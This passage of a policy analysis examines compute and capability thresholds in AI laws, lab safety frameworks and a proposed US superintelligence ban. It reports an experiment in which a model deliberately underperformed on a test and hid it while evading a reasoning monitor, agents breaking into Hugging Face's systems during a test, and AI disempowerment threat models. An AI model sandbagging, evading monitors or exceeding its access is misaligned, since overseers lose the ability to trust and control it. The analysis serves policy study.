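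The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The Commission reads "the market" broadly, to include internal uses that are essential to a service or that affect people's rights. But a developer that used a new model only to speed up its own research could still argue that the rules didn't yet apply. This gap matters for AGI in particular because developers would probably use it only for their own research in its first months.

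### The American and Korean lines

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the European figure. New York's RAISE Act began with a test based on the cost of training, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition of amendments that brought it close to California's law. South Korea's AI Framework Act also took effect in January 2026, and its enforcement decree sets the compute figure.

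| Law | Compute line | Revenue test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or designation | None | Test the model, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model |
| California SB 53 | Above 10<sup>26</sup> | Over $500 million a year for the heavier duties | All frontier developers report on new models and serious incidents; large ones also publish and follow a safety framework |
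| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Above 10<sup>26</sup> | Over $500 million a year for the heavier duties | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents |
| South Korea's AI Framework Act | At least 10<sup>26</sup>, with further conditions | None for the safety duties | Identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's life, and run a system for managing them |

These duties are mostly to plan, test and report. None of the four laws requires a developer to stop training for crossing the compute threshold, though some proposed bans on superintelligence do use compute in that way. The laws differ more in their deadlines and penalties. A developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and will have 72 hours in New York. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, while the maximum fine under the Korean act is 30 million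 won, or roughly $20,000. Illinois legislators have considered going further. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* mentioned bills there and in New York in 2025 that included annual third-party audits.

Some well-known models fall between the European and American thresholds, which differ by a factor of ten. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in July 2024. That is nearly four times the amount at which a model is presumed to have systemic risk under EU law, but too little for it to count as a frontier model under California law.

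Besides the compute threshold, Korea considers how advanced the system is and how far it might affect people's lives, safety and rights. In Europe, meeting the threshold is enough unless the developer proves otherwise. Europe can also designate a model below the threshold, a power that California lacks.

### Most countries have no line

Laws that set a compute threshold are unusual. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills from places that regulate general-purpose AI but have no leading developer of their own. These places include the EU, Japan, India, Brazil and the United Kingdom. Fifty-nine of the documents (58 per cent) contain provisions on general-purpose AI without defining it. The other 42 contain 52 definitions between them.

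A legal definition can lack a usable boundary. In 15 of the 17 jurisdictions with any definition, a developer finds out whether a rule applies by comparing its model with a written description or by looking at the kind of content it produces. Only the EU and Korea add a numerical trigger and a power to designate. Schwab and colleagues classify compute thresholds as "capability-based" scoping, which slightly overstates how directly compute measures capability. About two thirds of the definitions do not mention the ability to perform a variety of tasks, although that is arguably what makes AI general.

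Schwab and colleagues found that three quarters of the 20 binding instruments they reviewed leave general-purpose AI undefined, while nearly half of the non-binding ones define it. They warn that they chose the jurisdictions deliberately and built their scheme partly from the EU Act, so the EU was always likely to look thorough. They also used AI models to extract much of the material. But the contrast between binding and non-binding texts doesn't depend on the EU, and it suggests that legislators find it easier to regulate general-purpose AI than to define it. A training compute threshold lets them regulate it without a definition.

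### What legislators get from the number

The California report suggests comparing possible thresholds by when someone can know the figure, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. Compute does very well on timing because a developer can estimate it before training starts. For Llama 3.1, the rule of thumb multiplies 405 billion parameters by about 15.6 trillion tokens and then by six, which gives 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the figure Meta reported. Meta had to choose both the parameter and token counts before it started training. Benchmark scores and user counts are available only after training, which is too late to impose duties about how the company trains the model.

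Training compute is also fairly easy to measure. Two engineers with the same records should get roughly the same total, which can't be said of METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. Measurement is harder for outsiders, who need access to those records or to the data centre. Developers once published their figures, but many of the largest no longer do.

A company's own judgement about whether a rule applies is a weak foundation for a law. New York City required employers to audit automated hiring tools but let them decide whether their tools were covered. The California report cites Wright and colleagues (2024), who checked 391 employers and found that 18 had published an audit. An employer can always claim that a person made the real decision. It is harder for a developer to claim that a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations falls below a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>.

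A compute threshold also exempts small developers, because hardly any university or young start-up spends enough on one model to reach it. On Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, a developer might get 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. At that rate, 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, which costs around $14 million at $2 an hour, and 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP costs around $140 million.

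Finally, training compute gives regulators some information about capability. When developers use similar methods, models trained with more compute are usually better, and for years the best model was generally among the most expensive to train. Recital 111 calls compute only "one of the relevant approximations" for capability.

### When less compute makes a better model

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and the much more capable GPT-5 that August. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 had probably taken less compute to train, because OpenAI had found that extra training in reasoning could improve a model with less compute than making the underlying model bigger. If so, a legal threshold set between the two amounts would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5. Epoch expected this to be temporary, since OpenAI would eventually scale up the new kind of training as well. Still, the example shows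 that ranking models by training compute can put them in the wrong order of capability, even when one company released them six months apart.

A developer can also spend computing power after training. A model that reasons for longer, or makes many attempts and keeps the best, can solve problems it would otherwise fail. Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3's standard harness varied widely with reasoning effort, even though its training was the same throughout. None of the extra reasoning counts towards a training threshold.

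Distillation causes a different problem. A developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher", and the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities without anyone repeating the teacher's training. If a teacher with 100 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens, at about two operations per parameter per token, that takes 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on those tokens takes another 1.8 × 10<sup>23</sup>. Even if the developer counts both, as the European rules on synthetic data seem to require, the total is less than 4 per cent of the systemic-risk threshold. Including the teacher's own training would make the total much larger, but Recital 111 does not mention it.

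New York's legislature tried to deal with this in the bill it passed in June 2025. A model distilled from a frontier model would itself have counted as one if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. At the H100 prices above, distilling the student in this example costs about half a million dollars, so the rule would not have covered it.

The best-known model below the European threshold is DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024. The Chinese company reported that V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a third of the threshold. A month later, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that rivalled OpenAI's best public model on several tests. The California report cites DeepSeek as proof that a small organisation can build a hugely influential and potentially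 risky model.

### How quickly the line wears away

Better training methods let developers reach a given capability with less compute every year. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, the compute needed for that capability falls tenfold in log 10 / log *g* years. The table starts with a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Falls below 10<sup>25</sup>, the EU's systemic-risk line | Falls below 10<sup>23</sup>, the EU's guide figure for a general-purpose model |
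|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3.9 years | 11.8 years |
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| Sixfold | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |

At the sixfold rate, a model that only a frontier developer can build in late 2026 would take so little training compute by the end of the decade that it would not count even as a general-purpose model under the Commission's rough guide.

The rate of algorithmic progress is known only roughly. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year. The estimated halving time ranged from five to 14 months, equivalent to yearly gains of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. The paper measured how well models predict text, and other abilities, such as finding software flaws, may not improve at the same rate.

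*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the measured gain came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run, so progress for small models had been far slower than people assumed. If that remains true, powerful capabilities will take longer to fall below a low compute threshold than the table suggests. Distillation has the opposite effect. It would be a mistake to write any row of the table into a law, but even at the slowest rate listed, a capability that initially requires ten times a fixed threshold's compute would fall to that threshold in about four years.

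### Up or down?

Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary, for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. These two developments are reasons to move the compute threshold in opposite directions. With better algorithms, a dangerous model may need less than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But there is also reason to raise it, because cheaper hardware lets unremarkable companies afford 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

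The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which keep improving, and this favours raising the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A model that just crosses it in 2026 is unlikely to match the most advanced ones, yet the Commission must presume that it does. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update. The Commission had not committed to one, although LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) had listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year.

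Raising the threshold would spare many developers pointless paperwork, but it would also leave out any smaller model that could do real damage. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous after a better model comes out. The Act addresses both the leading models and particular dangers, and the Commission can't choose the right number until it decides which of the two it is worried about.

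California has postponed the same choice. Its Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds concede most of these failures. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, recommends using compute only to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and basing developers' obligations on what that look finds. The California report likewise says that measures of cost, including compute, "should not be used alone", and that compute may work best as a cheap initial screen.

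On this view, the GPT-5 example is less damaging than it looks, because a filter doesn't need to rank models correctly as long as it passes the ones that matter to the next stage. The European procedure is fairly close to this design. Developers first notify the regulator and can then argue about the particular model, which gives the developer of a harmless model some chance of exemption.

The reply is much weaker for missed crossings, because a second stage can't help with a model that never reaches it. The EU's power to designate models partly addresses this, if the scientific panel has enough information about models that nobody was obliged to report. In California, a distilled model below 10<sup>26</sup> operations is not a frontier model, regardless of its capabilities.

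The report mainly advises choosing a measure that fits the rule's purpose. A legislature that wants to protect start-ups can use company size. One that fears misuse can use test results, as companies' own safety frameworks try to do, although the report questions whether many of the tests are trustworthy enough yet. One that worries about widespread dependence on a model can count its users. The report also recommends letting regulators replace the measure altogether, not just change the threshold.

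Legislators followed this advice only in part. The report cautioned in June 2025 against thresholds based on ordinary properties of the developer, since a small company can build a risky model. Three months later California enacted a law whose heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Exempting smaller companies makes sense as economic policy, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars on a plan to release no product before it had built superintelligence. A developer that kept to such a plan could train a model of any size without ever reaching the revenue threshold.

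### Do developers stay below the line?

No developer is publicly known to have cut a training run short to avoid one of these laws. Meta published how much compute it used to train Llama 3.1 about a week before the EU Act entered into force, and made no visible effort to limit the amount. DeepSeek stayed below 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but American export controls had restricted its supply of chips, and a cheaper model was worth having regardless of the law.

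This is weak evidence that avoidance doesn't happen. Public estimates of training compute can be wrong by a factor of two, so outsiders would have trouble detecting a cluster of models at 9 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Enforcement in Europe is also only two months old. Companies do respond to thresholds elsewhere. In France, where many labour rules begin at 50 employees, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found unusually many firms with 49.

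The leading AI companies have little reason to imitate those firms, since they are many times over the European threshold and a better model is worth far more to them than the cost of compliance. The temptation is greatest for a developer that would otherwise finish slightly above 10<sup>25</sup>, because it could stop training a little early with almost no loss of quality.

A company could also start from somebody else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies an existing model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the largest Llama 3.1, a third is about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A company could therefore add more compute to that model than the whole systemic-risk threshold and, on the Commission's present reading, still not count as its provider. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission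 meant this rule to protect the many businesses that make small adjustments to open models, which did not require it to consider adjustments that large.

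## Do thresholds for specific dangerous capabilities work better?

A capability threshold is set at one specific ability, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. Unlike a compute threshold, it is meant to measure the danger itself. Most of the AI companies' if-then commitments use this kind of threshold. In September 2026, OpenAI announced for the first time that one of its models had reached the highest level in its policy.

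The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, held a meeting on AGI at the US Capitol in September 2025, with about 80 people from government, industry and research. The Federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports that participants thought benchmarks, such as a law school admission test, were a poor guide to strategic risk. They preferred to define advanced AI by whether it could automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods, or shape military outcomes.

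The speakers still had different dangers in mind. One described AGI as "scalable general cognitive labor", another as "deception machines" that would leave governments unsure what was true, and a third as a system that could "automate the process of automation". A government would need a different rule for each danger, which is a good reason to name the danger instead of writing a single rule about "AGI". But the federation's suggested thresholds are also loose. One is the ability to "contribute meaningfully" to military or strategic decision-making, and a chatbot that summarises reports for a general might already meet it.

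### The lines in company policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. It includes only dangers that OpenAI can measure and that could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each kind of capability has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making known weapons, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or if it can make a biological threat without human help once connected to equipment.

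A High rating in biology or cyber requires OpenAI to protect the model from theft and guard against misuse before releasing it. A Critical rating also requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified them.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework work similarly. Under Anthropic's original policy, a model that reached a threshold needed a higher "AI Safety Level", a set of protections named after laboratory biosafety levels. When a Google DeepMind model reaches a "critical capability level", the company is supposed to strengthen its security and, before release, review a written case that the remaining risk is acceptable.

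The table paraphrases Anthropic's thresholds as they stood before a rewrite in February 2026, and Google DeepMind's as of September 2025.

| Ability | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | High: helps novices make known threats. Critical: helps experts make new ones | Helps people with basic technical training make and use a weapon; a higher line covers help to state programmes | Gives people with modest resources enough help to cause severe harm |
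| Cyberattacks | High: automates attacks on reasonably protected targets. Critical: breaks into many well-protected systems unaided | No formal threshold, but Anthropic monitored the risk | Gives enough help with major attacks to cause severe harm |
| AI research | High: like giving every researcher a good mid-career assistant. Critical: full automation, or a fivefold speed-up | Does an entry-level researcher's job; a higher line is roughly two years of progress in one | Substantially speeds up AI progress; a higher line is automating any of Google's AI research teams |

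The companies don't agree on which dangers belong on the list. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI had stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed society-wide solutions. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation.

### Astra reaches Critical

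A model reaches OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold if it can build working zero-day exploits of every severity, with no human help, for "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit uses a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and a hardened system is one strengthened against attack. A model also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

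OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

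OpenAI was also dealing with a real break-in. During a cyber test in July, its agents had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold until 28 August.

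On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company declared that Astra had reached Critical. It released the model two days later. The evidence appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a long report on the model's abilities and risks:

- Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI suspects that this is too high, because Astra solved one task by recalling a different flaw from the one it had been given.
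- OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a hardened browser and told it to break in, without offering any ideas. It succeeded after 29 hours, but against a version that lacked some of the usual protections. It took another 12 hours to break into the official release.
- Within 12 hours, Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.
- Irregular, an outside testing firm, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 realistic challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

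This evidence is much better than any offered for the claim that Astra was AGI. But it doesn't settle whether Astra met the threshold as written, because the threshold requires "many" hardened targets and OpenAI describes only two in detail. "Many" is vague, as is "most economically valuable work", but the problem is narrower here because people who disagree about "many" can at least look at the same browser exploit. OpenAI may still have been right not to wait for a third or fourth target.

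### What the framework required

| What the framework called for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Start on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold | Tightened security on 7 August, before it was sure about Astra |
| Halt development until it has specified safeguards for Critical | Held back its largest run and paused other work, but continued smaller training under new controls |
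| Update the framework before any model reaches Critical (an expectation, not a firm duty) | Announced on 18 August that it would change the framework, then judged Astra by the 2025 wording |
| Release a model only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Its leaders judged the safeguards sufficient, and it restricted the most advanced cyber abilities |
| Use outside testers "when available and feasible" | Had Irregular test Astra's abilities and four private firms try to defeat the safeguards |

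OpenAI followed much of its framework, and the delay was real, but it is doubtful that OpenAI met the requirement to halt development. A critic had pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities, and it was still doing so in August 2026. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until it had standards for those capabilities. OpenAI could reply that its new controls were the standards, so it needed to stop only the work that didn't meet them.

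OpenAI could also reply that no model had officially reached Critical before September. It declared the threshold crossed and the safeguards sufficient in the same announcement, so there was never a period in which the framework clearly required a complete halt. Any company can avoid a clear requirement to halt in this way if it decides both when a model has crossed the threshold and when the safeguards are sufficient.

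The restricted release shows how a capability threshold can lead to restrictions short of a ban. In a test of writing demonstration exploits, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests with the ordinary safeguards and 92 per cent for security professionals vetted through OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme. The model can still write the exploits, so the protection depends on the safeguards working and on OpenAI vetting applicants well.

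OpenAI warned that its monitors might stop legitimate users from doing harmless tasks, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

### AI that does AI research

Automated AI research is the capability threshold closest to AGI. A system that could do everything an AI company's researchers do would match people in a broad and difficult kind of work, and it might build successors that could match them in other kinds. It could also speed up AI development too much for people to supervise it.

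A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024. It reaches the Critical threshold if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and the pace can continue for several months. Anthropic's higher threshold is a sustained twofold acceleration, so models should reach it before OpenAI's fivefold one if both companies measure progress in the same way.

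In September 2026 the two companies published results that are hard to fit together.

| Measure | Result | What it seems to show |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High threshold | Astra was below it on 3 September | AI is not yet as useful as a mid-career assistant for everyone |
| OpenAI's "automated research intern" | OpenAI claimed to have reached it on 6 September | AI can do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled person a few days |
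| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | 26 per cent in August, up from under 1 per cent in February | AI is taking over research quickly |
| Anthropic's twofold acceleration | Anthropic has not declared it reached | AI has not yet doubled the overall pace of progress |

All four results could be true. The intern works on tasks that people choose, and according to Help Net Security, it needed human help on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully. Anthropic also counts work that Claude leads under human supervision, and it used its own models to make the ratings. Still, a reader who saw only the intern claim or the 26 per cent figure would think AI research was much closer to being automated than a reader who saw only the thresholds.

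The share of work that AI does is a different measure from how much it speeds the work up. Suppose a project consists of steps that must happen one after another, and AI does a share *s* of them instantly. The whole project then goes 1 / (1 − *s*) times as fast. A share of 26 per cent makes it only 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the speed requires 50 per cent, the level of automation at which Sarma and colleagues want governments to reconsider their plans. OpenAI's fivefold speed-up requires 80 per cent.

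Real research could be slower, because people have to check the AI's work and wait for computers to finish experiments. It could also be faster if AI tried many more ideas than people have time to try. So nobody can tell from Anthropic's index alone how much AI speeds up research.

OpenAI's tests have a similar gap. They measure useful parts of a researcher's job, but the threshold is about the effect on the whole company, which depends on how those parts fit together. In one test, Astra found the causes of 32 of 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix, which was below the level that OpenAI treats as a sign of High. In another, Astra improved the training of a small language model, but OpenAI acknowledges that this does not show it can run training at the largest scale.

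*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on a discussion forum, argues that the Critical threshold would take effect far too late. If "several months" means six, AI research at five times the normal speed would produce two and a half years' worth of progress (the post rounds this up to three) before OpenAI could confirm that the pace had lasted. At twice the normal speed, it would produce one year's worth. The post also objects that OpenAI never defines a "generation" of models, and that self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluator in the report on GPT-5.5, an earlier model.

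The post itself proposes a halt once METR's 50 per cent time horizon, measured by an independent body, reaches two months. This is clearer, but METR's results for Sol show how much would depend on the scoring. Two months of full-time work is about 350 hours. At the post's assumed rate of one doubling every three and a half months, a model with Sol's usual score of 11.3 hours would be about 17 months from the threshold. If cheating counted as success, which raised Sol's score to more than 270 hours, the model would be little more than a month away.

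Outsiders can't do much better, because the companies hold the best evidence. Sarma and colleagues want developers to track automation in a standard format, but expect them to be reluctant to share the figures for fear of helping competitors or attracting regulation.

### Anthropic changes its pause commitment

Anthropic once had the clearest promise to stop. Its original policy was to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded what the company's safeguards could handle. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would now pause for lack of safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

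Anthropic's reason was that pausing on its own could make the world less safe, since the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while competitors pushed ahead. In place of the old commitment, the company promised to publish safety roadmaps and regular reports on the risks of its models.

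Critics saw this as giving up the most important part of the policy. The newsletter Transformer titled its article on the change "The end of voluntary pauses". Chris Painter of METR told Time that he understood the decision but worried that without firm thresholds, the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

Anthropic's argument about competitors is serious, but the same facts were available when it made the promise in 2023. A pause was always going to be expensive, and competitors were always likely to be close. The new condition also adds a second judgment. Because the policy is voluntary, Anthropic itself decides both whether its model is dangerous and whether the company is significantly ahead.

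Since at least April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change publicly, remain more protective than the other developer, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk. This clause is narrower than Anthropic's exception because it applies only after a competitor has released such a model.

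In August 2026 the companies did not act as their policies suggested they would. OpenAI, whose framework used the word "halt", slowed down but kept part of its work going. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this slowdown with Anthropic's position that its most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Two weeks later, Anthropic, which had weakened its promise to pause, disclosed that it too had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

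### Better than AGI, with the same judge

Capability thresholds have one large advantage over AGI as a trigger, which is that they describe what might go wrong, so people can see what to do. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president suggested that the model had brought in the AGI era, but the remark led to no action. The company's finding about the model's cyber ability did lead to action, including tighter network controls, delayed training and restricted access.

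Specific capabilities are also easier to test, though OpenAI often treats a threshold as reached because it can't rule that out. It treats Astra as High in biology for this reason. In one test of laboratory know-how, Astra scored 63 per cent, below the 80 per cent that OpenAI uses as a warning level. OpenAI then counted every question Astra had refused to answer as correct, since a refusal might hide knowledge, and the score rose to 90 per cent. This caution is sensible for weapons, but it makes the result depend heavily on how often the model refuses.

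Precaution can also make a threshold less informative. OpenAI explained in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cyber. If every new model gets the same label, the label no longer distinguishes them. The post also describes High as including working zero-day exploits "against well-defended systems", which sounds much like Critical.

The opposite mistake, in which a test understates what a model can do, may become harder to catch. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide the fact, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberately wrong answers. Astra did this only when instructed, but OpenAI concluded that if the model ever tried it covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

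Most of the objections concern OpenAI's control over its own framework. OpenAI writes the thresholds, chooses the tests, decides what counts as adequate protection and can change any of these. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders make the final decision, with oversight from a board committee. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework just as its models approached the Critical thresholds. The rewrite may well make the rules stricter, since OpenAI had found real gaps in them, but the company could also loosen them. California now requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but they still write it themselves.

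OpenAI assessed Astra itself and still reported a result that delayed the model and invited scrutiny. A company determined to hide the problem could have cited Irregular's finding about fully hardened targets. Candor was probably easier because the framework allowed a release with safeguards. Calling the model too good at hacking for ordinary users could also help advertise it. A threshold that permanently banned the model would test the company's honesty much more.

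A list of capabilities can also miss a danger that comes from how people use a model or how it behaves. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, before the company had declared any model Critical. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attack, but its research systems lacked the same protection. Before the incident, the company had not monitored every internal run in which a model could use tools.

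OpenAI's response included a much more modest trigger, which doesn't require anyone to decide whether a model is AGI. Automated monitors now check all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, looking for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. An alert about a likely violation of a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it covers.

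## How would a ban on superintelligence define what it bans?

A permanent ban needs a better definition than a temporary pause does, because its errors are much harder to undo. A developer that pauses a training run because of a false alarm can restart it the next day. On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill that would make it a crime to build or deploy superintelligence in the United States.

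Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would also pause work on other advanced AI and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. People who broke the rules or tried to get round them could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and give up its charter.

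The bill is unlikely to pass soon in a Congress that Republicans control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it did not yet have a number when its sponsors unveiled it. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that the sponsors want Democrats to make it a top priority if they win both chambers in the November elections. In that case, Sanders and Casar would still have to reintroduce it, because unpassed bills expire when this Congress ends in January 2027. President Trump, who told the United Nations in September that he would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in", could also veto it.

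### From "match" to "exceed"

Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September, before releasing its full text, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. Most writers would call that AGI. In their press release of 23 September, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the sponsors raised the standard by requiring an AI to exceed people across "most domains".

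The change makes a large difference to which existing systems the ban might cover.

| System | Early wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| A chess program | No | No |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Arguable, since it could pass many professional exams | Very unlikely |
| GPT-5 (2025) | Probably, since it did as well as an educated adult in several areas | Unlikely, since it got full marks in only two of the ten areas Hendrycks and colleagues score |
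| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Almost certainly | Depends on which people and which domains count |

OpenAI released Astra on the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill, and under the early wording the release would probably have been a crime. The summary also put the new agency in charge of supervising "the destruction of artificial superintelligence", which, taken literally, could have included chatbots that hundreds of millions of people use. The sponsors probably didn't want this. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he spoke warmly of the medical breakthroughs AI might bring.

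The later wording is a clear improvement, but a lawyer still couldn't tell OpenAI with confidence whether Astra was legal. Neither summary specifies whether "human" performance means that of a typical adult, a trained professional or the best person alive. They also don't list the domains. Suppose a model exceeds people at mathematics, programming and computer security but not in seven other domains. It is legal, because three out of ten is not most. If a regulator then divides each of those three domains into three narrower ones, the same model exceeds people in nine out of 16 and becomes illegal.

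The sponsors' later summary also leaves out the phrase about easy modification. Without that phrase, a developer might make a banned system legal by removing a tool or adding a filter that anybody could undo. But the phrase also makes the developer responsible for what other people can get the system to do. If someone else's harness could raise a model's score on the law's test as much as Nvidia's did for Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3, the developer might have been selling an illegal system without knowing it.

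### The power to overthrow a government

An AI that fails the first test can still count as superintelligence under a second one. The early summary covered systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government. The later summary adds the destruction of humanity and drops "undermining". Dropping that word was sensible, since AI can already write propaganda that could undermine a government. Overthrowing the US government is still a little odd as an example, because it would not disempower most of humanity.

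This test has the advantage of specifying the danger. It would cover a system that could design a pandemic pathogen and release it, even if the system had poor memory and no social skills. A definition based on "most domains" might miss that system.

Nobody can safely run an experiment to see whether a model could defeat everyone else. Testers can check whether it finds software flaws, carries out plans that take weeks, copies itself to other computers or persuades people to help it, but they would then need a theory of how these abilities combine into that power. They would also have to judge how well everyone else could resist, so a model might become illegal because a government had neglected its computer security, then legal again after the government fixed the problem.

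The second test is written as a ban on a capability, but only the outcome would prove beyond dispute that a system had it. By then the remedy might not work, because a department can supervise the destruction of a system only if neither the system nor the people using it can stop the department.

### Warning signs and a pause

The bill also has provisions that would take effect earlier. Casar told reporters that it would ban AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call. These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify its own functions. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes self-modification only as a warning sign to watch for.

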